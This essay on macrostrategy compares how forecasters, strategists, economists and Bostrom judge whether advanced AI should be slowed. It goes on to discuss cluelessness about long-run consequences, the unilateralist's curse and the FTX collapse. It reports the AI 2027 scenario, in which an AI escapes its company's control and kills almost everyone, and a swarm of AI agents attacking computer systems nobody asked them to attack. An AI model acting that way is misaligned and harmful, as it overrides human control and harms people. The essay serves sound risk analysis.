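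The two standards would also rank some measures differently. Ord thinks full-scale nuclear war is about 50 times as likely as a nuclear war that permanently destroys humanity's potential. Preventing nuclear war therefore saves many lives in the near term but does less to reduce existential risk. A longtermist with a fixed budget would probably move some money from preventing nuclear war to reducing risks from AI and pandemics.

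### What a client settles

A client helps decide whose benefits count. The mayor's flood wall might send water faster towards the next town downstream, but she has less reason to count that harm because the people there don't vote for her. Under the 2003 circular, as Cordes describes it, agencies should concentrate on citizens and residents of the United States and report effects abroad separately. Macrostrategists have no client to limit whose benefits they consider, but nobody has asked for their advice or has to act on it either. The paper on superintelligent AI leaves concrete policies to later work. That work will be policy analysis, since the paper expects that the policies would have to fit a particular actor's powers and constraints.

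Governments also set the standard for evaluating policies. American officials changed the discount rate in 2023 and changed it back in 2025, and agencies had to follow both times. No official body decides for macrostrategists how much a future person counts. Bostrom suggested that those who are unsure imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to its probability. Someone who gave 60 per cent to a time-neutral theory and 40 per cent to one that counts only people who will exist anyway would imagine the two groups bargaining. The time-neutral delegates might agree to faster medical research in return for more spending on safety. This avoids letting the most probable theory decide everything, but the person still has to choose the percentages.

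Policy analysts can question a client's goal, as Bardach's advice about homelessness shows, but they must usually recommend something by a deadline. Macrostrategists can put off a verdict, and Bostrom advises people who suspect they have missed a crucial consideration to avoid hasty and irreversible acts. In his list of signs, he says it is unclear whether economic growth is good, an answer that a finance minister would probably not accept from an adviser.

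## One question put to each field: should advanced AI be developed more slowly?

In his 2014 talk, Bostrom guessed that AI should arrive a little more slowly than it would by default, so that people had more time to prepare. By November 2026 the chief executive of a leading AI company was proposing laws to slow AI down. People in several fields have studied the pace of AI, but each first turned the question into one they could answer with their own methods.

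### When will it arrive?

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025 as a forecast in the form of a story. The story describes month by month how AI might take over programming and then AI research, and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. It has two endings. In one, an American company races a Chinese rival and loses control of its AI, which eventually kills almost everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people stays in control.

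The group's founder, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a good forecasting record. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an earlier blog post he wrote about the years to 2026 reads like a slightly garbled history of what happened. OpenAI later hired him, and he left in 2024.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors included many numbers with dates attached so that people could check the story. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on these measures was about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, and later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. Their forecasts have moved in both directions. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reports an update that put autonomous coding in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought Kokotajlo's median date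 for an "automated coder" forward from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would sooner lay off all its human programmers than give it up.

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast in November that AI would probably surpass the best human AI researchers during 2027. It responded to an estimate by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with the research.

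The group's methods have changed too. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. If AI makes them 1.5 times as fast today, a gain of 0.5, and the gain doubles every six months, then after 18 months the gain would be 4 and programmers would be five times as fast. The forecaster still has to decide how large a gain amounts to full automation.

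The November forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Judging whether slowing down would do more good than harm also requires a forecast of what would happen if AI were slowed. The two endings of *AI 2027* compare racing with slowing down, but the group chose what happens in each, so the comparison illustrates a possible benefit without measuring it. The forecast dates are more useful for setting priorities, since a safety project that takes five years will probably come too late if superintelligence arrives in 2028.

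### What would rivals do?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) treats the pace of AI as a national security problem. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They ask how the United States can stay secure when other powerful states may also build superintelligence.

Their central idea is "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, named by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state tries to gain dominance through AI, its rivals can sabotage the attempt. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, go on to cyberattacks, and finally bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think states are already in roughly this position and want to make it more stable, for example by building data centres away from cities. They also want to keep advanced chips and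 AI models away from terrorists, and to make the United States less dependent on chips from Taiwan.

They expect the fear of sabotage to restrain the most dangerous projects, especially those in which AI takes over designing its successors. On this view, a crash programme by the American government would be a mistake because it would invite sabotage. They do not calculate a best speed for AI development.

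Whether the threat of sabotage deters a state from racing depends on what the state expects to happen if it holds back. Suppose it values winning the race at 100, having its project sabotaged at −50, and staying level with its rival at 0. If holding back would keep the two level, racing is the better choice unless the chance of sabotage is above two in three. But if the rival will race regardless, and coming second is also worth −50, holding back is as bad as being sabotaged, so racing is better unless sabotage is certain. The threat therefore slows AI down only if each state believes the threat will restrain its rival too.

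Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). They doubted that states could rely on finding and disabling a rival's project, and feared that plans for preventive attack would make a crisis more dangerous. MAIM requires a state to strike first, based on intelligence about how close a rival's researchers are to success, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack that everyone would notice.

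Both works concern whether a slowdown would hold, but neither estimates how much safer AI would be if it arrived five years later. Anyone deciding whether a slowdown was worth the danger of enforcing it would need that estimate.

### How much risk is growth worth?

The economist Charles Jones weighs AI's benefits against its dangers in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance each year of killing everyone. A planner who wants to maximise people's welfare chooses how many years to run the AI before switching it off for good.

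Jones assumes that a year of life is worth about six times what an average American consumes in a year. Running AI for the first year brings a gain of 10 per cent of a year's consumption and a 1 per cent chance of losing six times a year's consumption, which is an expected loss of 6 per cent. The gain is larger, so the planner starts. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. The planner stops when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

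How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the quantity called η in the Ramsey formula for discount rates:

| Value of η | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4% |

With η at 1, a planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction in return for enormous wealth. With η at 2, the planner settles for a little more wealth. Economists use both values. The annual risk of extinction matters just as much. If it is 2 per cent, the expected loss in the first year is 12 per cent of a year's consumption, and the planner never switches AI on at either value of η.

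These results change again if AI can also make people live longer. A planner who is reluctant to risk lives for money may still do so for longer lives, so the tolerable chance of extinction rises greatly. The basic model also omits the possibility that waiting would make AI safer, although Houlden has since explored versions that include it. An earlier model by Leopold Aschenbrenner supports faster development for a different reason. Faster growth can improve humanity's long-run chances in this model because richer societies spend more on safety and pass more quickly through the period in which they can build doomsday technologies but cannot yet afford much protection.

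Like Bostrom's paper on openness, these models show which facts would change the answer, but they do not specify what a government should require of an AI company.

### A proposal for a law

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has made proposals of that kind. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down because AI was doing more and more of the work of building its successors, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He also thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones.

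In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit to stop AI from improving itself without human involvement, and limits on the pace of the whole industry. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the law would also let the government block the release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

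The speed limit might be a waiting period during which a company could not use a new model to improve its successors. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic is adopting only 14. The company has also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

A policy analyst would check whether these measures could provide the extra year or two. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks they could not. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability. If each new model lets researchers work twice as fast as the one before, a 14-day wait before using it delays them by only 7 days, because they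 keep working at the old speed in the meantime.

| Waiting period | Delay per generation | Delay over six generations |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 7 days | 6 weeks |
| 60 days | 30 days | 6 months |
| 90 days | 45 days | 9 months |

On these assumptions, even the longest wait falls short of a year, and Anthropic's own wait makes little difference. The other measures might make up the shortfall, particularly a limit on the pace of the whole industry. A short wait could also help by giving evaluators time to find a dangerous fault before the model influenced its successors.

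Amodei opposes stopping AI development altogether. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. A grand strategist could examine the first reason, an economist the second and a forecaster the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports several of Amodei's proposals but complains that he asserts the third point more than he argues for it.

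It is also unclear whose goal the proposal serves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that a commercial race makes the dangers worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for slowing it. A rule that holds every company to the same pace can protect both the public and the leader's position. Amodei himself says that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves, because one company that did not comply could put everyone at risk. The value of the law therefore depends on who sets and enforces the limits, which an analyst could assess without deciding whether Amodei's motives are good.

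### What is the best date for people now alive?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks when superintelligence should arrive, from the point of view of people who already exist. He compares the choice to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

His first model offers only two options, launching superintelligence now or never. Without it, people have 40 more years to live on average. With it, they would face the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for as long as they lived, and would live for about 1,400 more years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

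(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

The 97 per cent figure is based on averages. A launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people and let the rest live for 1,400 years would also raise the average, from 40 years to 42, but few people would call that an improvement. Bostrom's later models partly deal with this problem by giving extra years less value when a life is already long.

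In the second model, people can wait while researchers make AI safer. The expected number of years that a person has left, if the launch happens after *t* years, is

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The first part counts the years before the launch. The second counts the years after it, provided that the person lives to see the launch and survives it. The annual death rates before and after are m₀ (1/40) and m₁ (1/1,400), p₀ is the risk of launching today, and *r* is how quickly safety research reduces that risk. Some of the best waiting times are:

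| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today: 5% | Risk today: 20% | Risk today: 50% | Risk today: 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when research moves at a moderate pace. If research is slow, waiting achieves too little to justify the deaths in the meantime, unless the risk is very high. A short wait is enough if research is fast, because most of the work is soon done.

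If a 20 per cent risk falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 8 months. Discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens it to 2.6 years. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, it is best to launch at once, and if extra years lose value as a life gets longer, it is best to wait 1.1 years, when the risk at launch is still 17.9 per cent.

Bostrom then separates the time it takes to develop the technology from a pause before using it widely, and summarises his conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest just after the technology exists, when researchers can test the real system. Amodei similarly thinks that researchers can learn more from today's models than they could from those of 2023. Suppose the technology is five years away and the risk is again 20 per cent, falling by a tenth each year until then. If the development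 time is fixed, the best pause is under four months. If people can choose both periods, the best plan is to develop the technology immediately and pause for 1.3 years, launching 3.7 years earlier than by default.

This reverses Bostrom's 2014 answer, at least for the period before the technology exists. In *full speed ahead*, Häggström treats the paper as an argument for rushing and finds that position abhorrent. But Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in a preface to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* he stresses that other important factors would affect which date is best overall.

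Real pauses could also differ from the ones in his models. Work might move to less scrupulous countries, or computers might keep improving during the pause, so that AI would advance suddenly afterwards. A temporary ban could become permanent. He thinks these dangers are smaller if the leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small example of this kind of pause. But he judges the present lead to be only a few months, which limits how much safety anyone can gain this way.

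### Counting everyone who could ever live

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) applied a different standard and favoured safety over speed. He estimated that every second of delay in settling our supercluster of galaxies loses the potential for about a hundred trillion human lives. Yet galaxies last for billions of years, so lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. He acknowledged that someone who counts only existing people has more reason to hurry.

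The 2026 paper leaves the impersonal calculation for later, but its formula is easy to adapt. If what matters is whether humanity reaches a good long-term future, the quantity to maximise is

e^(−λt) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))

where λ is the share of the future's expected value that each year of waiting loses. With the risk from AI again at 20 per cent and falling by a tenth each year, the results are:

| Who counts | Yearly cost of waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
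|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% of them die | 8 months | 19% |
| Everyone who could ever live, with other existential risks of 0.1% a year | 0.1% of the future | 29 years | 0.9% |
| Everyone who could ever live, with no other existential risks | One part in five billion of the future | 175 years | About one in 500 million |

Every row uses the same facts about AI. The first two differ only in the evaluation standard, which lengthens the best wait from months to decades. The third row is unrealistic, since safety research is very unlikely to keep its pace for 175 years, but it shows how much the impersonal answer depends on dangers other than AI, which the calculation assumes a successful superintelligence would remove. Toby Ord's estimates imply a figure close to the 0.1 per cent in the second row.

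Binder (2021), in *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, had already weighed the risk of launching against the other risks that build up during a delay. He was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people should accept more risk than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. In the table's terms, a new technique might cut the risk from 30 per cent to 15. People who care only about those now alive would wait at 30 per cent but launch immediately at 15, although waiting longer would still be better for humanity.

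The impersonal verdict could change for other reasons too. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* argues that a later arrival of AI would improve the future by giving society more time to deal with the other problems that rapid AI progress will bring. But it also predicts that authoritarian countries would then control more of the future, which would make it worse. If the second effect were large enough, slowing down could be harmful even though it reduced the chance of extinction.

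### The answers side by side

| Work | Question as restated | Product | Whose goal | Test of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* and its updates | When will AI reach each milestone? | A scenario and dated forecasts | Anyone who needs to plan | Events match the forecasts |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | How can a state stay secure while rivals build AI? | A strategy of deterrence | The United States, mainly | No rival gains dominance and no war breaks out |
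| Jones's model | How much risk of extinction is growth worth? | A best time to stop | A planner who maximises welfare | The assumptions fit the evidence |
| Amodei's proposal | What should the law require of AI companies? | Five principles and a waiting period | The public, as an interested company sees it | Companies slow down and use the time well |
| Bostrom's paper on timing | Which launch date is best for people now alive? | Best waiting times | Everyone now alive | No direct test |
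| *Astronomical Waste* | Does speed or safety matter more? | A priority | Everyone who could ever live | No direct test |

None of these works could settle the question alone. In Bostrom's model, the best time to launch depends on a forecaster's estimate of the risk. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, someone who shares Ord's estimate of 10 per cent should launch at once, while someone who puts it at 50 per cent should wait more than nine years. His pause would also require a grand strategist to judge whether rivals would respect it, and a policy analyst to write rules that companies could not easily evade. Forecasters depend on the other fields too, because a law like Amodei's would remove the assumption behind their dates. People in every field must also decide whose lives count, and neither better forecasts nor better intelligence about China can settle that.

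Several of the works would fit in more than one row. A reader who didn't know Bostrom had written his paper might well call it policy analysis, because it uses discount rates and quality-adjusted years of life, which are tools of health economics, and counts only people who already exist. Jones is an economist, but his planner doesn't work for a government and decides whether to gamble with the whole human race. The AI Futures Project is the hardest to place, because the same few people predict when superintelligence will arrive and advise on how to delay it. Besides its forecasts, it has published a plan called *AI 2040: Plan A* and a proposal for regulating AI in the United States.

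## How to tell whether a judgement of sign is wrong

A forecaster can compare a probability with what happened, and a government can measure some of what a policy did. Nobody can check in either way whether an intervention is good or bad in the long run, so a macrostrategist could be wrong about this for a whole career without any event revealing it. FHI's researchers knew this. Sandberg writes that the institute was based on the idea that people could investigate long-term outcomes with some rigour and learn things that matter for decisions, and testing that idea was one of its long-term projects.

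80,000 Hours admits that macrostrategists often cannot check their conclusions against reality, and suggests that newcomers first try jobs with better feedback, such as technical AI safety research. It still thinks the research has helped. People worried about AI used to focus on misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its designers did not intend. Partly because of macrostrategy research, some now work on preventing AI-engineered pandemics or on measuring how far AI disempowers people. Since nobody knows which dangers will prove real, 80,000 Hours considers it "robustly valuable" to work on more of them.

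This is a good argument as long as the extra work does little harm when the danger is not real. Suppose a danger has a 10 per cent chance of being real, and a programme against it would do 50 units of good if it is. If the programme wastes 1 unit when the danger is not real, its expected value is (0.1 × 50) − (0.9 × 1), or +4.1. If it instead does 10 units of harm in that case, its expected value is −4. The sterilisation policies that followed Paul Ehrlich's warning about famine did harm of this kind, and they too addressed a risk that someone thought was neglected.

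### The cluelessness objection

The philosopher James Lenman argued in *Consequentialism and Cluelessness* (2000) that people know almost nothing about the total consequences of what they do. He was arguing against consequentialism, the view that consequences alone make actions right or wrong. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* set out his argument in steps. Actions that affect who is born have vast effects that nobody can trace. Many important actions are of this kind, and many trivial actions help to cause them. The foreseeable consequences are therefore a tiny part of the total. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives the example of Johann Kühberger, a cathedral musician who said that as a boy he had saved the young Adolf Hitler from drowning in the Danube.

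Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, rejects the ideas that an act's distant effects fade away or cancel out. If you stop to help an old lady across the road, you slightly delay other people, and some of them will conceive a different child that day as a result. Everything that child does is then partly an effect of your stopping. The effects are also unlikely to cancel exactly. If there are 10,000 later effects, each as large as the help itself and equally likely to be good or bad, their total will on average be about 80 times as large as the help, in one direction or the other.

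Greaves thinks people can still decide what to do in such cases, because stopping to help is no more likely than walking on to produce a future dictator. The unknown effects therefore add nothing to the difference in expected value, which comes from the help itself. Lenman objects that this treats possibilities as equally likely whenever no evidence separates them, and that this rule can contradict itself. If you know nothing about a book's colour, you could give red a probability of one half (red or not red) or one in ten (red or one of nine other colours). Greaves agrees that the rule fails in general, but argues that some restricted version must be right, because medical researchers rely on one to interpret their trials.

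She thinks the problem is harder when people have specific reasons to expect large indirect effects in both directions and no agreed way to weigh them. Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, which gives out bednets that save children's lives and so may change the size of the population. Mogensen adds that researchers disagree about whether saving children makes the population larger, since parents may respond by having fewer children, and that a larger population might produce more inventions but also put more strain on nature.

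Suppose that saving a child is worth 1 unit and makes the population larger, and that the long-run effect of the larger population is worth either +20 or −20 units. These numbers are invented.

| Chance that a larger population is bad | Expected value of saving the child |
|---|---|
| 40% | +5 |
| 50% | +1 |
| 52.5% | 0 |
| 60% | −3 |

The unknown effects cancel only if the probability that they are good on balance is exactly 50 per cent, and the evidence gives no reason to choose that figure. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves cannot distinguish the easy cases from the hard ones, which would make the problem worse than she believes.

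Mogensen considers a donor whose evidence supports only a range of probabilities, such as 40 to 60 per cent. Under what he calls the maximality rule, the donor should prefer one action to another only if it has the higher expected value at every point in the range. The Make-A-Wish Foundation spends an average of about $7,500 to grant a wish to a critically ill child, while the charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2018 that bednets could save a young child's life for about $4,500. Under the rule, neither would count as better than the other. Mogensen is also sceptical about projects aimed directly at the far future, because nobody has good evidence that they achieve their purpose.

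He admits he cannot prove that a reasonable person's range must be so wide. A stricter rule that allows only actions that are best at some point in the range might also rule out the wish. A donor who thinks population growth is harmful should probably pay for family planning, and one who thinks it beneficial should pay for bednets.

### Consequences that nobody has thought of

In the bednet example, the donor at least knows what to worry about. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that people have not conceived of many of the futures that matter. Someone who had never considered that a superintelligent AI might pursue the wrong goals could easily have decided that faster AI was good, since it might help with every other danger. Adding a probability for the missing possibility does not solve this. *Unintended Consequences* (2026),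 which formally models such a decision-maker, explains that people could give missing possibilities some probability if they knew what those were, but they may know only that something is missing.

In *Cluelessness*, a 2026 summary of the argument on the EA Forum, DiGiovanni bases it on three premises, which run roughly as follows:

1. To justify preferring an action for the good of all, you need reason to expect that an ideal version of yourself, who could add up all the consequences, would rate it higher.
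2. You cannot have such a reason if your understanding of the consequences is too coarse.
3. Everyone's understanding of the consequences for the whole cosmos is that coarse.

If the premises are true, no macrostrategist is justified in calling any intervention good or bad on balance. DiGiovanni thinks that honesty and compassion, for example, can still guide people who cannot judge the total consequences of their actions.

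### What the replies concede

Some replies defend consequentialism but, even if correct, don't help donors or anyone else judge the sign of an action's effects. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, argues that ignorance of consequences is no worse a problem for consequentialists than scepticism is for people who believe in a world outside their minds. *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, an EA Forum post with the same title as Lenman's article, argues that a moral theory can be true even if nobody can reliably tell which actions promote what matters.

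*Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) offers more practical help. It argues that although people may be unable to predict the results of a single act, statistical theory gives them good reason to think certain patterns of action tend to turn out better. This works best for actions that people have repeated many times, such as keeping promises, and is less useful for slowing down nanotechnology, which has no track record.

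Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, would keep a single best guess and accept that it is fragile: further thought could easily change it. The bednet donor's guess about population is more fragile than the guess about malaria deaths and matters more, so it is the better one to investigate. An author who follows Lewis can state a sign today but must admit that it could reverse next year. Lewis also argues that people who beat chance on hard geopolitical questions should beat chance at comparing actions. The 2022 forecasting tournament gives this only weak support, because participants' accuracy on near-term questions was unrelated to their views about 2100.

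*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. People may know the relevant facts without having worked out what follows from them. In this model, they can estimate how much they have probably missed and use that to help decide how long to deliberate. But the model does not help with facts that nobody has discovered.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's summary replied more bluntly that if the argument fails, people should do what already looked best, and if it succeeds, they might as well do the same, because no other action has better expected consequences. In the second case, though, they cannot claim that the action is justified by its consequences, and other reasons might favour a different one. Loyalty, for example, might lead a donor to choose the local hospital over a programme to prevent extinction.

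The dispute is still open. In August 2026 the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of DiGiovanni's argument and received 76 essays. Aldred and Tremlett (2026) report in *Results* that the philosopher Elliott Thornley won first prize, but that the judges withheld a larger prize of up to $50,000 because no essay had significantly changed their minds. Two of the three judges were Mogensen and DiGiovanni, so their decision is weak evidence that the critics failed.

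Greaves points out that choosing a job or deciding whether to have children involves the same kind of conflicting reasons, and most people manage without despair. However, someone who takes the wrong job usually finds out. Macrostrategists cannot rely on finding out, but they can say which assumptions their judgement of sign depends on. Others can then examine a claim such as "bednets help if the chance that a larger population is bad is below 52.5 per cent", even if nobody can yet settle it.

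### Why nobody can tell when a ladder has ended

Bostrom said his ladder of arguments about voting stopped only because "we ran out of steam". We can't tell from the last argument anyone has found whether another one would overturn it.

A simple model shows how much this matters. Let *q* be the chance that there is at least one more reversal to find, and suppose it stays the same after each discovery. The present verdict will match the final one if the number of remaining reversals is even. The probability of that is

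1 / (1 + q)

If *q* is 10 per cent, the present verdict has a 91 per cent chance of matching the final one. That chance falls to 67 per cent if *q* is 50 per cent, and to 53 per cent if *q* is 90 per cent. Someone who expects many more reversals should therefore be only slightly more than 50 per cent confident in the present verdict, but has no reason to switch to the opposite one.

Nobody knows what *q* is. The nanotechnology ladder has six reversals, but Bostrom said that this line of reasoning first came up with nanotechnology, so other ladders may be shorter. Ten years without a new argument might mean that people have found all the arguments, or that nobody was looking. Bostrom thought crucial considerations might still turn up in several areas. One is insect sentience, because there are so many insects that, if they are sentient, a policy's effect on them could outweigh its effect on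 people.

### Bostrom's remedies

Bostrom had no "crisp answer" to this problem, but he suggested several things to try. The most cautious is to avoid hasty acts, particularly irrevocable ones. A donor who waits a year can still give the money away, whereas a laboratory that publishes instructions for making a dangerous virus cannot take them back. But waiting can also be irrevocable. If countries can agree to ban a weapon only before any of them has built it, a delay may permanently end the chance of a ban. The advice is no help in choosing between acting and waiting in such cases, because either could be an irreversible mistake.

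Bostrom also recommends more analysis, which he gives as the reason for his own work. More analysis could reveal a mistake, but in the model, finding one more reversal makes people no more confident unless it also lowers the chance of another. Researchers have an interest in recommending research, so they should say in advance what result would persuade them to stop and act.

His third suggestion is to change expected values by less than a new argument seems to require, because other new arguments will probably follow. Suppose a project looked worth +100 until someone produced an argument that it was worth −300. Giving the new estimate a weight of 20 per cent makes the project worth +20, while a weight of 50 per cent makes it worth −100. The sign changes at 25 per cent. Discounting new arguments prevents large swings in the estimate, but someone still has to choose the weight. It also favours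 whichever argument people heard first, which is reasonable only if that argument has survived more criticism.

The imaginary parliament of moral theories keeps people from relying entirely on one theory. It helps less with uncertainty about facts, because delegates who care about total consequences are still clueless about which actions have the best ones. Bostrom suggests that people who despair of working out what is best for the universe might give more weight to nearer and more convenient goals, at least until their views settle. Someone who is partly selfish and partly altruistic, for example, might follow the selfish part more. Bostrom's suggestion is close to DiGiovanni's view that other values can still guide people, but it is a reason to do less macrostrategy.

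Finally, Bostrom would build civilisation's capacity to deliberate wisely. He would focus less on giving people more power and more on making them inclined to use it well. He calls this "robustly desirable", although he accepts that a crucial consideration could show it to be wrong. The inclination to use power well is hard to separate from power itself, since a group that attracts talented people and money in order to think better also becomes more powerful.

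### When several people can act alone

A group can make a harmful mistake even if each member is usually right. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explained how in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose five laboratories could each publish a discovery that would do more harm than good, and each has a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging publication to be good. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is

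1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67

or 67 per cent. With 20 laboratories it would be 99 per cent. The most optimistic laboratory decides for everyone, and it is the one most likely to have overestimated the benefits.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should share their reasons or defer to the group. If the five laboratories voted and followed the result, the chance of wrongly publishing would fall to about 6 per cent.

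Both figures assume that the laboratories make their mistakes independently. Macrostrategists read the same papers and often share funders, so they may all make the same mistake. If their errors always coincided, the chance that somebody acted would be only 20 per cent, but voting would not reduce it. The best check would then be to ask someone who reasons differently.

Deferring to the most cautious person is not always safer. If any one of five governments can block a useful treaty, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one will block it.

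### A judgement from 2014

One judgement in Bostrom's list of signs is now old enough to test against some of what followed. He said that faster and better growth of the effective altruism movement looked "very good in many ways, robustly good". He gave no reasons, and he was speaking at one of the movement's conferences. He was also close to the movement, since Sandberg describes a substantial exchange of ideas between it and FHI.

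Sam Bankman-Fried was a student when the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, encouraged him to earn a lot of money and give it away. Bankman-Fried started the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in 2019, and in 2022 its Future Fund promised more than $100 million to projects that were mostly meant to improve the long-term future. FTX collapsed that November with about $8 billion of its customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. The bankruptcy administrators later recovered enough to repay most customers what their accounts had been worth when FTX collapsed, but the customers missed a large rise in cryptocurrency prices.

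The collapse showed that a growing movement can come to depend on a few rich donors and lend them its good name. Many projects lost their funding, and some organisations had to return money they had received. Anyone who took "robustly good" to mean that growth had no serious downside was wrong.

Bankman-Fried's fraud does not prove that effective altruism's growth was bad on balance. He might have committed a similar fraud if he had never heard of effective altruism. An action can also be good in expectation and still have a terrible result. Suppose that in 2014 you were 90 per cent sure that growth was good, and thought a scandal on this scale was twice as likely if growth was bad as if it was good. After the scandal, you should still be about 82 per cent sure that growth was good.

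By Bostrom's standard, the movement's effect on AI probably matters more than the fraud. Effective altruists paid for much of the early research on controlling AI, which he lists as good. But Open Philanthropy, the movement's largest funder, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and major donors to the movement's causes were among the first investors in Anthropic. FTX also invested about $500 million in Anthropic. If this money brought powerful AI sooner, it had an effect that he lists as bad. Nobody has measured which effect was larger, so the sign of the movement's growth is still unknown more than twelve years later. Bostrom's judgement would have held up better if he had called the growth promising but dependent on what the movement did about AI.

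### Who chose the standard?

Carla Zoe Cremer, then at FHI, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk raised a political objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that influential research on existential risk relied on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines longtermism, a form of utilitarianism and the hope that people will use technology to transform themselves. Few people hold all these views, but those who do have helped decide which futures count as catastrophes for everyone. Cremer and Kemp wanted researchers to separate the study of extinction from this ethical outlook, and to let many more people take part in decisions about risk.

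The definition of existential risk covers lost potential as well as extinction. People everywhere might vote for a permanent ban on settling space and live contentedly on Earth for the next billion years. Someone who measures potential by how many people could live among the stars would call the ban an existential catastrophe, while many of the voters would call it a success. They could disagree about whether the ban was good even if they agreed about every fact.

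An argument does not become false because a small group thought of it, but people who share a premise are less likely to notice that it needs defending. Another reply is that nearly everybody wants to avoid extinction. Shulman and Thornley's cost–benefit analysis, for example, supports spending far more on preventing catastrophes without giving any weight to future generations. This reply works for pandemics, but not for less widely shared goals such as filling the galaxy with people.

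The most serious reply is that if the question concerns everyone who will ever live, voters are a small group too. Future people cannot vote, and governments often neglect them, so a macrostrategist might reasonably defend them against a majority. But nobody elected the macrostrategist to represent them, so an author who takes this position ought to show how the conclusion changes under other people's standards.

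### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can check how many assumptions a judgement of long-run sign depends on and whether anyone has tried to overturn it, but can't establish whether it is correct. For example, a reviewer could apply both checks to Bostrom's judgement in the 2014 talk that computer hardware should improve more slowly.

1. Identify the standard and try another. Bostrom uses existential risk. Someone who counts only people now alive has more reason to want faster hardware.

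2. Ask what the author is comparing. "Slower hardware" could mean a worldwide slowdown or one country falling behind, and these could have opposite signs.

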